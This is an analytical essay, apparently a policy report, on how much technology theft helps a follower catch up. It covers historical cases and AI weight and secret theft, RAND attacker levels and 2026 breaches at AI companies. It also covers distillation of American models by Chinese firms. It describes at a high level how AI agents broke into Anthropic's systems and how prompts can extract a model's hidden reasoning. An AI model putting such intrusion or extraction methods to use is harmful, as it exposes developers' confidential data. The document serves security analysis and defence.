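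Espionage had a modest overall effect. In 1989, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. Without espionage, the ratio would have been about 3.1 according to the 2017 estimate. The 2020 estimate implies about 3.3, if the actual gap is the same in both versions. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step, spying removed between a twentieth and an eighth of the gap that would otherwise have existed. If the leader grows at a steady rate, a gap on this scale is proportional to the number of years the follower is behind. This share can therefore be loosely compared with the share of the lag that theft removed for the Soviet bomb, which was between a quarter and a little under half.

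Most of what the Stasi's informants sent was probably of little use. The Stasi graded many of the items and gave only 2.8 per cent of those the top grade, "very valuable", but those top-graded items account for much of the gain in productivity. Items with low grades also appear to have helped, which has no obvious explanation and suggests that the grades or the estimates are rough.

The gains also went mainly to industries that were already close to the West German level. The estimated effect was about twelve times as large where the initial gap was smallest as where it was largest, and in the most backward branches it could have been zero. This is probably because engineers who were nearly as good as their West German counterparts knew how to use the information. Chinese AI developers are only about seven months behind, so they should also be well able to use what they take.

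Electronics received by far the most stolen information, yet West Germany's advantage in it grew from about 4.8 times in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached about 6.6 times without the spying. So the theft helped, but West German firms were improving faster than East German firms could absorb the stolen information.

In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the East German optics and electronics group Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples for a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered much of the material between May and September 1988. Zeiss presented a working chip that September, but Japanese firms had been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany never managed to make them in large numbers.

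Espionage also reduced East Germany's own research. Branches of industry that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. On the 2017 figures, the lost research cancelled roughly a quarter of the gross gain. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, judged the whole programme a failure. She argued that its secrecy clashed with the openness that good research needs, and that East Germany spent money on stealing technology instead of developing it.

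Glitz and Meyersson agree that East Germany's own research suffered but still count the programme as a success. They estimate that it brought a benefit of around 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988. The foreign intelligence service's last head said its annual operating budget was about 13.5 million Deutsche Mark and 17.5 million East German marks. That budget leaves out what companies spent on using the information, so the true return must have been much lower than these figures suggest, but the programme would have made a loss only if the hidden costs were very large. Both views can be right, since a programme can pay for itself many times over and still leave the country far behind.

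### Two Soviet copies of American machines

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept them, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them exactly. According to research by the historian Von Hardesty, reported by CBS News, workers at 900 factories and research institutes measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 drawings. They finished the design in one year and built aircraft in the next. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order.

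Boeing took 25 months to go from an order for prototypes to the first flight of the B-29, so having a finished example to copy did not make the Soviet project much faster than the original. But Boeing had been studying large bombers for some years, and Soviet industry had built nothing so advanced. Soviet engineers also did not have to copy the engine, because they had been developing a suitable one since before the war, and the project would probably have taken longer without it.

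The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, entered service in 1949, five years after the original. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*, the Soviet air force had more than 270 of them by 1950. They could attack Western Europe and Asia but did not have the range to reach the United States and return. By then the American air force was flying the much larger B-36 and testing jet bombers. Tupolev enlarged the Tu-4 design twice to extend its range, but the government cancelled the second attempt in favour of the Tu-95, a new aircraft with different engines.

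The project may have been worth more for what it taught Soviet industry than for the aircraft itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits it with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest suppliers. Glitz and Meyersson found the opposite in East Germany, where theft displaced the country's own work. Perhaps the difference is that Soviet factories had to learn to make every part to American standards and kept those skills when they moved on to their own designs.

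The Soviet Union had less success copying computers. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs, which was new at the time. IBM began delivering them in 1965. At the end of 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to build a compatible family, the Unified System, and the first models went into production around 1972. By then IBM had already announced the System/360's successor, the System/370, and the Soviet bloc's version of it came in the late 1970s. Both times the copy arrived about seven years after the original.

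The main attraction was IBM's software, which would have taken the Soviet bloc many years to write. IBM published manuals that specified what each instruction had to do, and programs were easy to copy. Making the hardware was slower, because Soviet and East European factories could not produce circuits and disk drives as good as IBM's. East Germany was among the quickest. Glitz and Meyersson cite Macrakis's account that its engineers had reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, including a System/360, and that the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year by 1973.

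Following IBM meant giving up some of the Soviet Union's own designs, such as the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer that it put into production in the late 1960s. The Soviet bloc also could not start on a new generation until IBM had shown what it would be. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) similarly says that Soviet espionage in general often ended in technical dead ends. The defence of the decision to follow IBM is that a native line of computers would have had very little software. Nobody can say how far that line would have got, so the case does not prove that copying left the Soviet Union worse off, but it does show that a country can copy two generations in a row without getting any closer to the leader.

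### Complexity and know-how

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become so complex that a country needs an industrial and scientific base close to the leader's to copy them, and that this outweighs the help imitators get from globalisation and better communications. They made a shorter version of the argument in the Washington Post, in reply to warnings such as that of Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, that cyber-espionage could lead to history's greatest transfer of wealth.

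Before the First World War, Germany tried to match the British navy. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. China has taken longer in trying to match American stealth fighters. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed about eleven years later.

The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) explains why stolen designs have helped China less than one might expect. A fighter's engine has to be almost perfectly reliable, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is too high for an aircraft with only one engine. Drawings do not tell a manufacturer how to achieve that reliability, and the article describes China as lagging in engines, aerospace software and stealth.

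The comparison is imperfect because Germany in 1906 was about equal to Britain as an industrial power, while China in the 1990s was far poorer than the United States. That must explain some of the difference between three years and eleven, but two cases cannot show how much comes from the complexity of the weapons. China's industrial base has also improved. It has shown J-20s with Chinese-made engines since 2021, so at least one bottleneck was temporary. And a country may not need to match the leader's best aircraft if it can build enough that are nearly as good.

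Theft may still have saved China time, since China might have needed fifteen or twenty years without it. The Gillis' argument best supports the claim that stolen information cannot substitute for an industrial base. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019) reports their view that complexity has reduced the advantage of espionage, so some advantage may remain.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a related argument about people rather than industry. They interviewed nuclear weapon designers and concluded that much of what the designers knew was tacit, such as how far to trust a computer simulation of a new weapon. Designers learned this by designing weapons, comparing predictions with test results and working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all the designers stopped work for long enough, the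 world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that later nuclear powers generally took longer to build a bomb than the United States had, although they knew it was possible, which suggests that each had to reinvent part of the work.

Something similar later happened in the United States. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make a material for one of its warheads. Most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left. The agency had also kept few records, so the loss was partly due to missing documents.

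The slowness of later nuclear powers is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it looks. Plutonium production set the date of the first Soviet test, so a long programme need not mean that its designers lacked skill. In the mid-1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and after about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. Nobody built it, so the experiment did not test manufacturing. But it suggests that able people can recreate design knowledge fairly quickly, at least for a simple weapon, and that the need for tacit knowledge delays copying more than it prevents it.

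### Chipmaking machines

Lohn gave extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines as an example of tacit knowledge. Air and glass absorb light of such a short wavelength, so the machines work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Without them, Chinese factories can make advanced chips only by slower and more wasteful methods.

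In December 2025 Reuters reported, in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*, that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, who reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype could generate the ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the prototype may be far from a machine that a factory can use.

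ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers were selling chips made with the technology by 2019. If China meets its target of 2028 or 2030, it will have gone from prototype to commercial chips in three to five years, compared with ASML's eighteen. China's chips would still arrive about a decade after the first ones, and ASML delivered the first machine of its next generation at the end of 2023.

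The project seems to owe at least as much to hiring as to stolen documents. One would expect this from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since know-how that only people hold can still move when those people do. Lohn lists recruitment, through schemes such as the Thousand Talents programme, among the ways China acquires American technology. An engineer who leaves may therefore be a bigger loss to the leader than a stolen set of drawings.

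### Choosing a comparison

The outcomes of these cases differ so much that an analyst could support almost any conclusion about AI by picking the right one. One way to choose a comparison is to assume the thief already has every document and file the leader owns, then estimate what it would still have to buy, build or learn to match the product, and how long that would take. The more that remains, the less the theft is worth, and the more the case resembles the Tu-4 or the EUV machine.

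| What the thief takes | Value in the file | Equipment still needed | People still needed | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | nearly all | AI chips to run the model | a modest team of engineers | IBM's software for the System/360 |
| Algorithmic secrets | much of it, if the method is written down | compute to train new models | researchers who can make the method work at scale | Fuchs's reports on implosion; East German industries close to the West German level |
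| Chip designs | a moderate share | an advanced chip factory | engineers who know its manufacturing process | the 1-megabit chip |
| EUV machine designs | a small share | specialised parts from many suppliers | teams with years of experience | the Tu-4 |

The table is a matter of judgement, and other people would fill in parts of it differently. It also leaves out how quickly the product becomes obsolete, which can matter as much. IBM's software stayed useful for many years, and customers could keep running old programs on each new generation of machines, but a stolen AI model may lose most of its value within months.

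The four years the Soviet bomb took, and the years the Tu-4 and J-20 took, are poor guides to how long it would take to adapt stolen weights, because nearly all of that time went into making physical things. The System/360 case is more useful as a warning, because the Soviet bloc could get IBM's programs long before it could make enough good machines to run them.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to classify, since some are a single idea and others are mostly tacit knowledge. The East German results suggest that a few of the stolen secrets would provide most of the benefit, and that a close follower would gain much more than a distant one. They also suggest that the thief would lose part of the gain by neglecting its own research. The only available estimate of that loss is a quarter of the gain. It could be too high for AI companies that compete with each other, because it comes from a planned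 economy in which companies could order stolen technology from the secret police.

Chip designs are the least valuable of the three AI targets to a country without an advanced chip factory. A Chinese company that stole the complete design of one of Nvidia's latest AI chips could not have it made in China as drawn, because it requires a manufacturing process that Chinese factories do not yet have. Its engineers could learn from the layout and redraw the chip for a coarser process, but the new chip would be slower or use more power than the original.

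## How likely theft is and what preventing it costs the leader

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but since 2022 outsiders and employees have taken or gained access to much else at the leading AI companies, sometimes with very little money or time. The chance of a theft depends on how capable the thief is and how much speed and openness the developer will give up to prevent it.

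### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five levels by their money, time and skill. A developer is at security level 3 if its defences would probably stop attackers up to level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in 2026, so a developer can be at one level for its weights and another for its secrets. The table follows Romeo Dean's summary of RAND's attacker levels in *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027.

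| Level | Attackers | Budget up to | Time | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | $1,000 | days | – |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | weeks | – |
| 3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | months | about 10 |
| 4 | state agencies in their ordinary operations | $10 million | a year | about 100 |
| 5 | the most capable states, on a top priority | $1 billion | several years | about 1,000 |

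Level 4 operations are routine for a capable state, and more than 100 occur worldwide each year. A state would attempt a level 5 operation against only a few targets, but a model that could change the balance of power between two countries might well be one of them. For a national lead, the main question is therefore whether a developer could withstand operations at levels 4 and 5.

For algorithmic secrets, levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow much of it. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, networks divided into separate parts, and checks on suppliers. A company can do all this and still work much like other companies. At levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, pass vetting to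 government standards, and accept limits on their travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

Dean thinks the main difficulty in reaching level 3 for weights is restricting the high-capacity internet connections that leave a data centre. Insiders are the other difficulty. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could work with the weights as part of their daily research. Security professionals polled at workshops mostly thought that companies would need government assistance to reach level 5, and that doing so would take more than six months even as a top priority.

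### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need to know its methods to do their jobs, so the methods end up in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories.

By Dean's rough estimate, a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes a month out of the developer's data centres to steal a frontier model within a couple of months, but only about 1 kilobyte a month, or roughly 170 words of English, to steal useful secrets. Dean calls this a million times less, but by his own figures it is two billion times less. A developer can monitor for transfers of terabytes but has no comparable way to detect a leak of a few sentences. Dean also assumes that around 1,000 employees have broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

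The 1 kilobyte comes from Dean's definition of the security levels for secrets. He imagines ranking everything a company learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes. The company meets a level if attackers of that level's capacity would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting more than a tenth of it, or 1 kilobyte. This strict test probably overstates what a thief gains from so small a leak, because a paragraph can convey that a method works but little of the tacit knowledge needed to use it.

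Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which attackers could obtain secrets. The experts they consulted rated routes through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Employees also reveal secrets by accident, in conference talks or conversations with friends, and no technical control can fully prevent that. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a developer has to protect its weights to protect its secrets. If it thinks rivals are more interested in the model than in the methods, it may still reasonably protect the methods less, for example with security level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

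Limiting access helps, but the group has to be very small before the risk of an informant is low. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of employees with privileged access work for a rival state, willingly or under coercion, based on the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each employee is equally likely to be compromised, the chance of at least one informant in a group of *n* people is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is over 99 per cent for 1,000 people, 63 per cent for 200 and 39 per cent for 100. To bring it down to 10 per cent, the developer would have to limit access to about 20 people.

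Dean's rate could easily be wrong. In the 1940s many scientists sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union was an American ally for most of the time its spies worked on the project. A state trying to recruit AI researchers today would have to rely more on money, national loyalty or threats. But leading AI companies do not vet their staff as a government weapons programme would. Even at a fifth of that rate, a company with 1,000 well-informed employees would have a 63 per cent chance of employing at least one informant.

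### How Dean's forecast compares with events

In his April 2025 forecast, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights, with Google perhaps at level 3. He expected US companies to start moving to level 3 in 2026, as their models became more valuable. In his scenario, they reach level 4 only after China steals a model in early 2027. He thought going from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year, even for a top-priority government effort. He was more pessimistic about secrets. He thought US companies probably could not stop a level 3 attacker from taking them at any time in 2026, and he did not expect the companies to reach level 5 until 2028.

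These dates rest partly on anonymous polling at AI security workshops, where respondents strongly agreed that some state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than other experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but they are also among the few people who have seen how frontier AI companies protect themselves.

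Two incidents in 2026 fit the forecast for secrets. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. According to NDTV, they also got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository that holds most of its code. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models, and that the company has since taken steps against similar attacks.

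In the autumn, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up only a few months old, tried to break into Anthropic's systems as part of a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, its staff tried for several days without success and then set AI agents to work, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report says the messages included discussion of Anthropic's frontier models.

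Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code or weights. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, which gives it a reason to make the danger sound serious. But Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, reviewed the findings and considered them serious.

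Neither group had resources close to a state's, and both reached places where employees store or discuss unpublished work. That suggests OpenAI and Anthropic were no better than level 2 at protecting secrets in mid-2026, as Dean had forecast. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the security of weights, because neither group reached any, and outsiders cannot easily check how a company's defences would hold up against an attack by a state.

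RAND's scale describes attackers by budget and number of people, but Cathedral's AI agents did in hours what its staff had failed to do in days. If AI lets ten people do the work of a hundred, a developer that leaves its security unchanged will drop to a lower level on the scale. AI can also help defenders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), OpenAI used its own models to trace a hidden recording device to the employee who, it says, had planted it.

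### What thieves and intruders have taken so far

The table lists the main public cases, including intrusions by researchers who reported what they had found.

| When | Company | What outsiders or employees took or reached | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Google | hundreds of files on its AI chips and supercomputer software | jury conviction, under appeal |
| 2023 | OpenAI | internal messages, including details about GPT-4 | OpenAI confirms access to company-wide message channels |
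| March 2026 | Anthropic | source code of Claude Code, its programming tool | the code became public |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | employee accounts and the main code repository | the researchers reported it to OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | recordings of dozens of meetings | prosecutors' allegation, before trial |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | meeting transcripts and internal messages | Anthropic confirms part of it |
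| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | customers' data and unfinished models | press report citing unnamed sources |

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for governments, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, may be the closest known case since then. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that intruders got into customers' accounts in early October 2026 and in some cases reached confidential data and unfinished models. On 24 October, somebody broke into an outside provider that hosts the company's servers and got access to tens of thousands of files.

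It is not clear whose unfinished models these were, whether the intruders copied them, or whether any was close to the frontier. Most were probably much less valuable than a leading developer's next model. But the case shows that the security of weights depends on the least secure company that holds a copy.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of secrets. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at trial counted more than 500 files that Ding had moved to a personal account over about a year. An earlier indictment had alleged more than 1,000. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In 2023 Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan,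 to build systems for training large models. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Only Ding's trade-secret convictions still stand, although the case is often described as Chinese espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret counts, and Ding is appealing.

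The theft probably did not save any Chinese developer much time. The files described machines built around chips that Zhisuan could not buy or make, so at best its engineers could have learned from how Google had solved certain problems. The US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding in October 2026 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), more than three years after he copied the files.

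The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a listening device on 30 September in a room that executives used. Federal agents arrested an engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October. He is charged with unlawful interception of conversations and has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still before the courts. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

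The recordings he allegedly made could still matter. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that prosecutors described dozens of recordings from throughout September, many of which they think may discuss trade secrets, and said he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* adds that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

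Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. In mid-November they said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later, however, they told the court that he had trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge who released him on bond on 24 November: "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

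In the known cases, people obtained code, documents and conversations, as one would expect if these are harder to guard than weights. Former OpenAI employees told reporters they were not surprised by the recording device. According to NDTV, staff had warned managers about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, partly because anyone with access to the code could see details of projects they did not work on. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

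### Thefts nobody has noticed

The lack of confirmed weight thefts offers limited reassurance, because companies often seem slow to notice thefts and to tell the public about them. Ding copied files for about a year and kept his job until shortly after he had downloaded them to his own computer. If the prosecutors in the OpenAI case are right, somebody was recording meetings there for weeks before staff found a device that had been in place for only two days. Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own intrusions, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

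Espionage can go undiscovered for years, as it did in the Soviet atomic case. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and historians did not identify Seborer until 2019. Even a government with strong reason to look for spies missed some of them while finding them would still have helped. The theft of an AI model might come to light sooner if the thief released a product that behaved suspiciously like the original, but a careful thief could keep the model for internal use.

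The absence of public reports of a theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some state has already stolen frontier weights, and a 40 per cent chance that the public would have heard of such a theft by now. The chance of a theft that stayed hidden is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, and the chance of no theft is 70 per cent. Given that no theft has been reported, the probability that one happened is 18 ÷ (18 + 70), or about 20 per cent. Both inputs are guesses, and an analyst who thought discovery very likely would lower the estimate much further.

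If the "strong consensus" in the workshop polls means an 80 per cent chance of a theft in the five years to the end of 2029, the chance in any one year is about 28 per cent. If the true five-year figure is 50 per cent, the yearly chance is about 13 per cent. Given the respondents' likely bias and the absence of any confirmed case, a rough estimate of 10 to 25 per cent a year seems reasonable for the theft of a frontier US model's weights by a state. The chance that at least some useful algorithmic secrets leak in a given year must be close to certain, so the more useful question is how much leaks.

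### What protection costs

The least disruptive measures mostly protect weights. A developer can restrict the connections out of its data centres without much effect on its researchers' work. It can also use confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a chip processes it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among possible improvements to AI security, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth.

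Protecting secrets is a greater burden because it changes how people work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartmentalisation as the central principle, which means giving each person only the information their task requires. This reduces the number of people who could leak a whole method. But AI research depends on people noticing that a result in one project solves a problem in another, and a divided team will sometimes miss such connections or repeat work. Secrecy forced Kurchatov's physicists, for example, to rediscover results that he already had.

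Vetting takes time and shrinks the pool of recruits. Many of the best researchers in the US are foreign citizens, who may be hard to check, and some would rather work elsewhere than accept limits on their travel and conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract such people. Security also takes engineers away from other work. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of NDTV's sources.

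Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. A company that slows down bears the whole loss but shares the benefit of keeping a model from China with its American competitors and the rest of the country. This is one argument for the government to pay for some of the protection. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study included partnerships of that kind among their ten most important priorities.

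Their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Deterrence does not slow researchers, but it works only if the victim can discover the theft and identify the thief. The sanctions linked to Ding came far too late to protect anything. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and Irregular does not sell deterrence.

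### Weighing months lost against months kept

A leader can compare the two sides in the same unit. Let *s* be the fraction by which extra security slows its research, and *T* the period in months. The leader gives up *s* × *T* months of progress. Let *p* be the chance of a theft in that period without the extra security, *q* the chance with it, and *m* the number of months a theft would save the rival. The extra security keeps, on average, (*p* − *q*) × *m* months from the rival. It lengthens the lead if

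(*p* − *q*) × *m* > *s* × *T*

Suppose that better protection of weights cuts the chance of theft in a given year from 25 to 5 per cent. If the follower would be nine months behind without theft, but steals the model three months after its completion and needs two more to adapt it, the theft saves it four months. The protection then preserves an average of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 months of lead a year, so it helps the leader as long as it slows research by less than 0.8 ÷ 12, or just under 7 per cent. Restricting outgoing connections and hardening servers should slow research by much less than that.

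Protecting secrets is harder to justify by the same test. Because secrets leak often, it makes more sense to estimate how many months the leaks save the rival each year. Suppose they save it three months, and strict compartments would halve that to 1.5. If compartments slow the leader's research by 10 per cent, the leader loses 1.2 months a year and comes out slightly ahead. At 15 per cent, it loses 1.8 months and would do better to let the secrets leak. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much compartments slow AI research, so it is unclear whether level 4 protection for secrets would lengthen or shorten a lead. The measures at levels 1 to 3 are easier to defend because they are less burdensome and stop careless leaks as well as the cheaper attacks.

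The inequality leaves out some things that favour more security. When the leader slows down, a follower that learns from it through distillation and published work probably slows a little too. Security also protects against sabotage, and against criminals who would misuse a dangerous model but not threaten anyone's lead. And if AI systems come to do most of the research, a company would lose much less than it would today by restricting its secrets to 100 or 200 people, which is how level 5 becomes possible in Dean's scenario.

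Strict secrecy is also harder to justify when a thief cannot build on a stolen model, because the leader's next model then restores the lead, while a month of research lost to secrecy is not recovered. The inequality also treats the leader as a single organisation. If one American company adopted strict secrecy alone, it might fall behind its American rivals, and the country's lead would then be held by companies that had not adopted it. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage, but it would slow every company at the American frontier.

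## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Nobody has confirmed that a rival is running a stolen frontier model. But three US developers and three US agencies say Chinese companies have copied abilities from American models on a large scale by distillation, which means putting questions to models such as Claude and GPT, much as any customer would, and training their own models on the answers. Distillation has left more public evidence than any other large transfer of ability between AI rivals, so it is the best modern guide to how much stolen capability helps a follower.

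### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" model. Google researchers introduced the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student learned to match the probability the teacher gave to each possible answer. Companies that sell access to language models rarely show customers all of these probabilities, so a rival has to work from the finished text. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says distillation is commonly used today to make training data. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

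A follower that wants its model to program better might send a large set of programming problems to the teacher through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses, and store the answers. It would then discard the bad ones, which is easy with code because it can run each program to see whether it works.

Finally, it trains the student to reproduce the rest. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the student gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. For an answer of *n* tokens, training reduces the quantity

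−(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, and so on. If the student gives every token a probability of 0.5, this comes to 0.69, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. After enough varied answers, the student also does better on problems that were not in the set.

A teacher model's reasoning steps are often more useful for training a student model than its final answer. The bare solution to a hard mathematics problem teaches the student little, but the steps that led to it show a method. Many US developers therefore hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. However, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that a carefully worded prompt can still get a model to reveal it.

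CNAS describes two other uses of the teacher that don't involve imitating it. The follower can have the teacher remove errors and duplicates from its training data. It can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the student toward answers that get high grades. Any model can grade simple arithmetic, but judging whether the student has correctly translated a large program into another language takes a very capable one.

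### How this differs from holding the weights

Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The follower still has to pretrain its own model, and distillation teaches that model only the skills that the follower's questions bring out. Someone who has the weights has all of the original model's abilities, including those nobody thought to ask about, and can also read its hidden reasoning and full output probabilities.

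A distiller also depends on answers from a developer that wants to stop it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the defences that US agencies recommend, which include switching suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller could then spend weeks training on worse answers, whereas a developer can't degrade weights that have already been stolen.

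Distillation does have one advantage over theft, because the teacher model runs on the leader's chips, while a thief has to supply the hardware to run a stolen model.

### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed account from a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A summary of the post, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, gives more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted agentic skills, the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, according to Just Security's *The Case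 for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had bypassed its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name the company responsible.

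The US government's fullest statement on distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

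| Company | Period | Main abilities sought | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | reasoning, legal work, writing | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 | software engineering, mathematics | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | software engineering, customer service | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | reasoning, software engineering | Claude, Gemini |
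| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | coding, agentic tasks | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | step-by-step reasoning | Claude, GPT |

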